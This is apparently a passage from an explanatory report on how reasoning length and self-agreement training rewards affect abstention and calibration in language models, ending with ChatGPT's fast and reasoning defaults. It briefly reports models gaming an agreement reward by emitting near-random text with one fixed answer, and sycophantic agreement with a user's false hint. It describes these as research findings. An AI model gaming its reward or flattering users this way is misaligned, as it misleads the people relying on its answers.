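The smallest model lost about 15 points, while the largest lost none even though its replies also became much shorter. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the effect of brevity because its replies hardly changed in length.

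Another method, Thinkless, trains a model to decide when to think at length. On these questions, its 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more than before (691 tokens, up from 487) but acknowledged the missing answer less often (36.4%, down from 53.2%). The training can evidently make a model abstain less often without shortening its replies.

Rewarding shorter reasoning can also improve abstention. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. They designed a reward for efficient reasoning about whether a task contains all the information needed to solve it. In several models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter. This fits the earlier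 finding from *AbstentionBench* that larger reasoning budgets tend to reduce abstention. But the reward targets one useful judgement, so the result doesn't show that a plain length penalty would have the same effect.

### Instructions to be brief

Prompting a model to be brief requires no training, but it controls length poorly. Ling and colleagues told their 7-billion-parameter model to output as little as possible. On GSM8K, its replies shrank from 1,629 tokens to 619 and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 87.7%. On AIME 2024, its accuracy fell by 5 points and its replies became longer. The bonus-trained version gave shorter and more accurate replies on both benchmarks.

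Zeng and colleagues added "Be concise." to the system prompt. On MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages, accuracy fell from 26.2% to 23.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.5% to 30.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but rose from 65.9% to 69.0% for Qwen3-8B. The rate at which models acknowledged that a question was unanswerable changed by less than 3 points in all three. The instruction barely shortened the replies to those questions, so this was a weak test of brevity. None of these tests had models answer questions about obscure facts in their own words, where a short reply might leave no room to correct a false premise or explain a doubt.

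### Whether fewer checks mean more overconfidence

None of these experiments on length penalties compared stated confidence with accuracy, so the idea that such training makes models overconfident is still a hypothesis. In the earlier example, a model that checks its work is right 90% of the time and one that doesn't is right 80% of the time. If training removed the checks and the model kept stating 90% confidence, it would be overconfident by 10 points.

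Some indirect evidence supports this. Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and backtracking from a model's reasoning, much the kind of text that a length penalty discourages, and the model became more overconfident. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) examines tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks became harder, models found fewer of the solutions with short reasoning but remained just as confident, whereas with long reasoning their confidence fell.

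Other evidence suggests that shorter reasoning could help. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* finds that larger reasoning budgets can raise confidence faster than accuracy, but limits the claim to small models and tasks designed to mislead reasoning. Lacombe and colleagues' results with larger budgets offer similar support, but only indirectly.

Nohara and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they measured how often a model's samples agree after training with length penalties. In three of four settings, the models with the shortest responses were less accurate than those with medium-length responses, and their samples agreed less often. A confidence estimate based on agreement would therefore have fallen along with accuracy. Stated confidence may behave differently. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with a length penalty and one without, and compare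 the ECE and AUROC of their stated confidence on the same questions.

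## Training rewards for agreement between a model's own answers

Some rewards directly target a model's agreement with itself, whereas length penalties change it only as a side effect. A model's most common answer to a question tends to be right more often than its rarer ones, so some researchers reward agreement instead of using an answer key.

### How a vote becomes a reward

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this training. In each round, the model writes 32 replies to each of 16 questions. The training program extracts the final answers and gives a reward of 1 to every reply with the most common answer to its question, and 0 to the rest. Training then continues as it would with an answer key.

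Suppose a model replies to a question eight times, giving one wrong answer four times, the right answer three times and a different wrong answer once. The table shows how far each reply's reward is from the average for all eight.

| Reply | Answer key | Majority vote | Share of matching replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (wrong) | −0.38 | +0.50 | +0.09 |
| Right answer | +0.63 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
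| Other wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.28 |

In the last column, each reply's reward is the share of replies that agree with it. A method called EMPO uses this reward after grouping replies by meaning, which helps when answers are sentences rather than numbers. This reward barely discourages the right answer here, but it still favours the wrong one.

Other rewards use the model's certainty about each token, and so need only one reply. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, set out the main formulas for a reply of T tokens:

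entropy reward = −(1/T) · sum over tokens of H, where H = −Σ p log p

self-certainty reward = (1/T) · sum over tokens of D, where D = Σ (1/V) log( (1/V) / p )

p is the probability of each possible next token, and V is the number of possible tokens. H is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly, and D measures how far the probabilities are from even. If there are only two possible tokens, moving from a 50–50 split to 90–10 lowers H from 0.69 to 0.33 and raises D from 0 to 0.51, so both rewards go up regardless of which token is the better choice.

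These rewards are attractive mainly because they don't need an answer key. Paying experts to write one is expensive, and nobody may know the answers to the hardest problems. Voting also adds almost no computation, since GRPO already samples a group of replies to each question. But Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration and correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

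### When the most common answer is wrong

In a hypothetical example, a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% and another wrong answer 10%. The most common answer always earns the reward, and each update multiplies that answer's share by e (about 2.72), then rescales all three shares to add up to 100%.

| | Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
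|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After one update | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| After two updates | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Agreement grows as accuracy falls, so someone who used agreement to measure confidence would trust the wrong answer much more after training than before. If the right answer had started at 50%, the same two updates would have raised it to 88%.

The damage is hard to reverse because right answers become so rare. Before training, the chance that all eight replies in a group are wrong is less than 2%, but after two updates it is about 45%. Even switching to an answer key would then work slowly. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named for this kind of failure, in which voting reinforces a mistaken consensus.

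Taking more samples doesn't help when the model is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with two possible answers, the one the model gives most often is wrong whenever its chance of being right is below one half. At a 40% chance, the right answer wins 35% of the time in a vote among three replies, but only 21% of the time in a vote among 15. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the replies, for example if they split 40–30–30.

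Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove a general version of this result. Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's likeliest answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is right. If p is its probability and q₁, q₂ and so on are those of the other answers, their equations imply that it grows at this rate:

growth of p = p² · [ (1 − p)² + q₁² + q₂² + … ]

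The rate stays above zero until p reaches 1, and it doesn't depend on which answer is true. In the example, it starts at 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.105. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately and that the penalty for drifting from the original model is small.

Across many questions, the same process can raise accuracy. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions a model gives the right answer 70% of the time, and that on the other 40 it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 20%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, its average accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. But agreement no longer distinguishes the two groups. It was 70% on the first and 60% on the second before training, and it is 100% on both afterward, so the AUROC of agreement falls from 1 to 0.5.

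### How training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, rewarding the model based on a vote among its own answers roughly doubled its original accuracy with all three sets. With two of them, this did about as well as training with an answer key.

On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while training with the answer key kept improving it gradually. The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because the model had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. The same happened on one of the other sets when training continued beyond two passes through the problems.

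Giving the same answer to every problem is worse than the outcome in Zhang and colleagues' proof, where each question ends up with its own most likely answer. A model that always answers "0" also agrees with itself perfectly, and learning to do that may be easier than learning mathematics. Agreement between final answers is therefore weak evidence about the reasoning that came before them.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that most of the models they tried failed under prolonged training with such rewards. When the rewards were based on voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pre-training on mathematics, made lasting gains, in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while but collapsed after 500 updates, as its answers converged on a single output. Training for self-certainty collapsed in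 every setting.

Their choice of problems probably made voting look worse than it would in ordinary use. They kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, spread evenly over the levels of difficulty. This excluded the easy problems, where a vote is nearly always right, and included many where the right answer is in the minority.

He et al., who include several developers of an early voting method called TTRL, report that performance rose and then fell with every reward of this kind they tested. The timing depended mainly on the starting model, not on engineering choices. They conclude that such rewards strengthen the preferences a model already has, which helps only if the model is initially more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones.

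### Why wrong votes can still help

Some results don't fit this explanation. With TTRL, the share of MATH-500 problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was correct rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. That share couldn't have risen if training only strengthened the answer that was already most common for each problem.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute the increase to the network's use of the same weights for every question. Each update sums the weight changes from a whole batch of questions. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on one question came from that question's own replies. A wrong vote on a question therefore has little effect on the model's answer to that question, and does harm mainly if the errors from many questions shift the weights in the same direction.

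A hundred pushes of equal strength in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times one push, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. Wilson and colleagues turn this into a formula for R, the size of the misdirected part of the voting update compared with the update from an answer key. If errors and correct pushes are equally strong, it reduces to:

R² = ε · [ 1 + (εB − 1) · ρₑ ] / [ 1 + (B − 1) · ρ ]

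B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong vote. The average alignment is ρₑ between errors and ρ between correct pushes, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 identical. These are the values of R when 30% of votes are wrong and ρ is 0.02, close to what they measured in one model:

| Questions per update | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Aligned errors (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
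| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove almost all the misdirection when errors are unrelated, even though 30% of the votes are still wrong. If the errors are aligned, R never falls below 0.3.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from voting were about as unrelated as those from random rewards. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the researchers estimated the direction of the average update under different rewards and compared it with the direction under rewards from the answer key. A score of 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated, though sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

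| Reward | Replies scored wrongly | Match with the answer key's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, some scores flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key, some scores flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |

Flipping labels by length marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right, so every wrong label pushed the model towards shorter answers. Rewarding self-certainty similarly favours a confident style on every question. This may be why training on self-certainty collapsed in all of Rahman and colleagues' settings, while voting sometimes worked. Voting matched the answer key's direction, within the margin of error, in all five models that Wilson and colleagues tested, including two Llama models.

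The comparison leaves out some of the hardest questions. Wilson and colleagues excluded questions that the model got wrong in all 16 replies because the answer key provides no training signal on them, although voting can still reward a common wrong answer. They also excluded questions that the model always got right. Together, these exclusions removed 92 of the 256 questions in the main model's first batch.

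Training with voting also produced a less accurate model than training with the answer key, despite their matching directions. After 20 updates, voting had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, close to the answer key's 26.2. But the accuracy of the model's most common answer among 64 rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with the answer key. Voting therefore mostly made the model give its most common answer more often, as He and colleagues would expect. It also corrected some of those answers. Of 66 hard problems on which the most common answer had been wrong, 13 now had a right one, about three times as many as chance changes between samples would produce.

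### When each result holds

Wilson and colleagues' findings come from single updates and short training runs, and the collapses happened later in training. Their runs covered about 5,000 questions (20 updates of 256), while Shafayat and colleagues' model reached its peak on DAPO after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 questions (400 to 600 updates of 16). The shorter runs already showed warning signs. By the end, the share of replies with a readable final answer had dropped from 84% to 75%, and the model's token choices had become much more random. The errors from successive updates also had slightly more in common than expected by chance.

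Batch size may also have contributed to the collapse. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared signal began to outweigh the noise at about 40 to 50 questions per update, and Shafayat and colleagues used 16. But they trained a different model, and nobody has repeated their experiment with larger batches to see whether that prevents the collapse.

Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many questions share the same error, such as a widespread misconception, or when training repeats the same questions and their errors accumulate. Repetition can't easily explain the DAPO collapse, which began before the model had seen as many questions as the dataset contains. A study by He and colleagues also found that small datasets were safer, and that training on them didn't collapse even when every initial vote was wrong. One possible reason is that the votes on a small dataset soon become unanimous, which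 leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce.

The starting model also matters. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's most frequent wrong answer, the one a mistaken vote would reward. Qwen models tolerated this on up to 70% of mathematics and science problems, while Llama models got worse at 50%. However, results from Qwen models are weak evidence for voting in general, because some Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

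### What happens to confidence

None of these experiments reports ECE or AUROC before and after training with votes. The closest measurement is Wilson and colleagues' comparison of agreement with accuracy. When they trained with votes, the average share of replies matching the most common answer went from 9 to 15 percentage points above accuracy. When they trained with the answer key, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. Agreement therefore rose faster than accuracy in training with votes, although this gap isn't a calibration error.

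Abstaining when two answers disagree would therefore catch fewer errors after enough of this training. RLCR, by contrast, made a model's stated confidences less contradictory without rewarding agreement.

Answer keys don't prevent overconfidence either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence results from rewarding whole replies for being correct. Zhang and colleagues found that the entropy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's reasoning on mathematics problems fell from 0.150 to 0.065 after training with votes among its own answers, and to 0.033 after training with an answer key. Unlike votes, however, an answer key concentrates probability on right answers.

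### Safeguards

Stopping training early is the simplest protection against collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the version of the model that scored highest. The agreement reward can't replace this check, because it continues to rise while accuracy collapses.

Other safeguards use evidence besides the vote, such as the result of a calculation run with an external tool. He and colleagues also had the model verify its own answers, which can work where checking a solution is easier than finding one. In their early tests, this kept improving the model without the usual collapse.

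Zhang and colleagues instead look at the steps before the answer. Their method, CoVo, favours replies whose intermediate steps already point to the final answer and don't drift towards another one later. On MMLU, an average of 82% of the steps in correct replies pointed to the reply's final answer, compared with 24% in incorrect replies. The researchers report that CoVo's rewards stayed accurate for longer than those from voting. So far the benefit to the trained models is small. On MATH-500, each of three models solved one or two more of the 500 problems with CoVo than with TTRL.

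Preparing the model beforehand made a larger difference in experiments by Rahman and colleagues. Voting didn't improve Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers then trained the base version of the same model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics and had it imitate worked solutions with explicit reasoning, after which voting improved it substantially. Imitating only the final solutions didn't have this effect. However, the preparation used solutions with verified answers, so the method now relied partly on an answer key.

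### The same answer to different wordings

A model can also change its answer when someone rewords the question. Co-Reward, one of the methods that He and colleagues survey, takes one vote among the model's answers to the original question and another among its answers to a paraphrase, then gives a reply a point for each winning answer it matches. This can expose answers that depend on the wording, but a wrong answer still earns both points if it is the most common answer to both versions.

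Consistency training has the narrower aim of stopping irrelevant parts of a prompt from changing the answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds, "I think it's Sydney." A sycophantic model agrees. To prevent this, developers record the model's reply to the question without the hint and train it to give the same reply when the hint is present, without using a vote or an answer key.

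Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied consistency training to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training against one kind of bias reduced biased reasoning of that kind by 86% on new tasks, and other kinds by an average of 37%. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared matching the model's replies with matching its internal activations. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well, but matching replies was better at preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

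Consistency training can't correct a model that already answers "Sydney" to the plain question. In principle, though, it needn't make the model more confident. A model that answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% is fully consistent if that split stays the same when the user mentions Sydney. A majority-vote reward would instead push "Canberra" towards 100%. Both studies mainly report results on bias and jailbreaks, not calibration, so they don't settle whether the model's original uncertainty survives in practice.

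## ChatGPT's automatic choice between fast and reasoning models

Training with a length penalty changes a model's weights so that it reasons less. A company can get a similar effect without training by choosing which model answers a question or how long that model may think. In August 2025, OpenAI made this choice automatic in ChatGPT. Four months later, it removed the automatic system for hundreds of millions of users and made a fast model their default.

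### One name for several models

ChatGPT users once picked a model from a long menu, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it introduced a router, a program that reads each message and picks the model to answer it. The name GPT-5 covered a main model, a "thinking" model that reasons before it answers, smaller versions of both, and a more powerful thinking-pro version. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many people took GPT-5 for a single model. Subscribers could also choose GPT-5 Thinking themselves, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

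A router has to choose before any model has answered, so it must predict how much reasoning would help. In simplified form, reasoning is worthwhile when:

(p_slow − p_fast) · v > c + w

Here p_slow and p_fast are the chances of a right answer with and without long reasoning, v is the value of a right answer, c is the extra computing cost and w is the cost of waiting. This is a way to think about the problem, not OpenAI's formula. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and the two costs add up to 5 cents:

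| Question | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Expected gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting miles to kilometres | 98% | 99% | 1 cent | Fast |
| An obscure fact the model never learned | 20% | 21% | 1 cent | Fast |
| A loan calculation with several steps | 60% | 85% | 25 cents | Reasoning |

A router that sent every difficult question to the reasoning model would waste time and money on questions about obscure facts, where reasoning adds little. It has to predict how much reasoning would improve the answer, which is harder than judging the question's difficulty. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routing, told Goldman that perfecting a router can be as hard as building a recommendation system like Amazon's.

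Reasoning replies can make up a large share of the total cost even when they are rare. Suppose a reasoning reply costs ten times as much as a fast one. If 1% of messages go to the reasoning model, the average message costs 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 times as much as a fast reply. At 7%, the average rises to 1.63 times, and reasoning replies account for 43% of the total.

### Complaints in both directions

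Some users missed older models that they had treated as friends or therapists, and developers complained of worse performance. Others disliked having no control over which model answered. Jiaxuan You suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other, but he couldn't confirm it.

On 12 August, five days after the launch, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". It also restored the older GPT-4o for paying users and raised the limit on GPT-5 Thinking to 3,000 messages a week for Plus subscribers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports a suspicion that OpenAI had used the router to send costly questions to cheaper models.

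Altman's own figures are evidence against that suspicion, at least on average. Shortly after the launch, he said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. But some heavy users may still have received less reasoning than before, because a router can save money on people who used to choose a reasoning model for everything while spending more on people who never chose one.

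Other users complained of too much reasoning. In *Can't turn off GPT-5 Thinking Mini*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for the default to be a quick model without thinking. Because such threads attract annoyed users, they can't show how common the complaint was.

In September, OpenAI let subscribers who selected GPT-5 Thinking choose how long it thought, and changed the default for Plus from "Extended" to the shorter "Standard". OpenAI said some users found the answers slow. Windows Report's *You can now choose how hard GPT-5 can "think" in ChatGPT* lists effort values of 64 for Extended and 18 for Standard, which it attributes to Bleeping Computer. The values are unofficial and have no stated unit, so the 72% drop doesn't necessarily mean 72% less reasoning.

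### The withdrawal

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and stopped switching models automatically for users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. GPT-5.2 Instant became their default, and they had to select "Thinking" from a menu to get longer reasoning. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

The magazine Wired broke the story of the withdrawal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises Wired's report and adds its own analysis. The explanations for the change come from different places:

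| Explanation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| It maximises choice | OpenAI's release notes |
| Free and Go users prefer the standard chat experience | OpenAI's statement to Wired, citing user feedback |
| The router reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning can take minutes | One unnamed source |
| Reasoning models cost more to run | The Decoder's account, without a named source |

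The first explanation is only partly convincing. OpenAI wrote that free users could "still" choose reasoning, so that option wasn't new. Anyone who liked the automatic choice lost it, although people who had complained about unwanted thinking gained some control.

The claim about daily users matters most but has the weakest support. If true, it would mean that the router failed on a measure of use, regardless of how it affected the answers. But even if daily use did fall, the router may not have been the cause, because it arrived together with a new model, the removal of popular older models and a personality that users found too reserved. Isolating the router's effect would require giving similar groups of users ChatGPT with and without it. OpenAI may have run such a test, but the published account doesn't mention one.

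The withdrawal also affected a safety feature, since the router had been sending conversations with people in distress to reasoning models. The Decoder treats this as a loss, and reports OpenAI's reply that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. The loss was probably smaller than it sounds, because in October OpenAI had already begun sending these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and faster.

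### Measures that favour speed

A company can automatically count waiting time, cost per reply and daily users. Answer quality is harder to measure because someone has to know the right answer. Users notice a two-minute wait but may never notice a wrong figure in a three-second reply. In the formula above, c and w are therefore much easier to measure than the difference between p_slow and p_fast. A company that relies on the easy measures will tend to choose fast replies even if it cares about accuracy.

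None of these metrics measures calibration. The episode shows what OpenAI selected its product for, but not which model, fast or reasoning, had confidence that better matched its accuracy. Daily use could fall whichever model was better calibrated.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI also reduced the thinking time of the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because, it wrote, "users prefer faster responses". The update shortened the Extended setting by mistake, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February. It bases such changes on experiments that balance quality against speed, but the notes don't include the results.

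### "Answer now"

By December 2025, ChatGPT also had an "Answer now" button, which lets the user stop a model's reasoning partway through and get an immediate reply. The router made its choice before the reasoning began.

Stopping a model's reasoning early doesn't always harm the answer, so The Decoder goes too far in arguing that the button is useful only for raising engagement figures and that anyone who wants a good answer should ignore it. When Yoon and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning about an Athenian reformer, it gave the right name at every point. But a user can't tell whether further reasoning would have changed the answer. In the same forum thread, another user described regenerating replies and tapping "skip" every time. That user firmly preferred speed, but we can't tell from the post whether the quick replies were right.

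### The case for a fast default

Many questions don't need long reasoning. TechRadar suggests using Instant for a question about the average speed of a jumbo jet and Thinking for a forecast of memory-chip prices. Its writer gets distracted after waiting more than ten seconds and forgets the original task, so the delay is a drawback even if the answer is better. Fast replies also use less processing power.

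Fast models have improved too, and the distinction between fast and reasoning models has become less clear. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, as using "light adaptive reasoning" on harder questions. A model like that can make some of the router's decisions about when to reason.

However, a fast default also applies to questions that need reasoning. Suppose 5% of questions are like the loan calculation, where reasoning raises the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points. Answering everything quickly would give only 1.25 fewer right answers per 100 questions. That loss is easy to miss in an average, but all of it falls on the questions where reasoning helps most. Letting users select reasoning themselves may recover few of those answers. Before the router, under 1% of free users' activity involved reasoning models, according to Altman's figures, and The Decoder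 believes most users don't know that the models differ.

### Defaults and settings in late 2026

OpenAI did not restore the router for free users during the following year, and it later removed automatic switching for many subscribers as well. In March 2026, it moved the automatic option into a configuration menu. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would provide both Instant replies and longer reasoning for Plus and Pro, with a slider to set the amount of thought. On 14 September, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking on those plans, except for safety purposes. OpenAI says that asking Instant to "think harder" no longer changes how much it reasons.

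OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists these options for late 2026:

| Plan | Thinking levels | Automatic extra thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Instant, with a "Think" button | No |
| Plus | Instant, Medium, High | No |
| Pro | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | No |
| Business | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | Optional setting |

Paying users who select GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol at every level from Instant to Extra High. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about the default model for free users, which is GPT-6 Luna in the October release notes and GPT-5.6 Luna in the later help page. Luna is OpenAI's name for its smaller, faster models.

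Two other features are meant to reduce waiting without asking the user to choose a level. "Fast answers", introduced in April 2026, gives a quick reply to common questions when ChatGPT has a "high-confidence answer ready". How often these replies are wrong depends partly on calibration. If the system required 95% confidence and were well calibrated, at most about 5% would be wrong. If it were overconfident, 15% might be wrong, and it would have skipped the extra thinking that might have caught the mistakes. OpenAI doesn't give the threshold or an error rate.

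GPT-6, which OpenAI began rolling out in ChatGPT on 7 October, can start replying while it is still reasoning and add to the reply later. This shortens the wait without cutting off the reasoning, but a reader who leaves early may miss a correction.

Anthropic and Google also offer adjustable reasoning, which Hobor and colleagues used in their tests, although Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning can't be turned off. The companies' consumer apps may default to different settings from those that researchers used. Google's app may have a shortcut like "Answer now". *Add a Quick Reply button for reasoning models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes one in the Google AI Pro plan, but a single user's account is weak evidence.

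### Error rates

OpenAI tested its newer default models internally on financial, medical and legal questions. Replies with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives only these relative reductions, so the figures don't show how often each model's replies contained an error.

The reductions imply that Luna's replies contained errors about 19% more often than Sol's, whatever the starting rate. This fits The Decoder's objection that smaller models are generally less reliable, although Luna still did far better than the previous default.

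Shorter replies may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI designed the updated Sol to leave out unnecessary detail, and a reply with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 33% of replies with 20 claims contain at least one error, compared with 18% of replies with 10. Counting errors per claim would show how much of the improvement comes from better knowledge rather than shorter replies.

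The test compares different models, so it doesn't show what users lose by choosing Instant over a higher thinking level of the same model. Chen and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which made fewer errors with written reasoning but gave worse probabilities.
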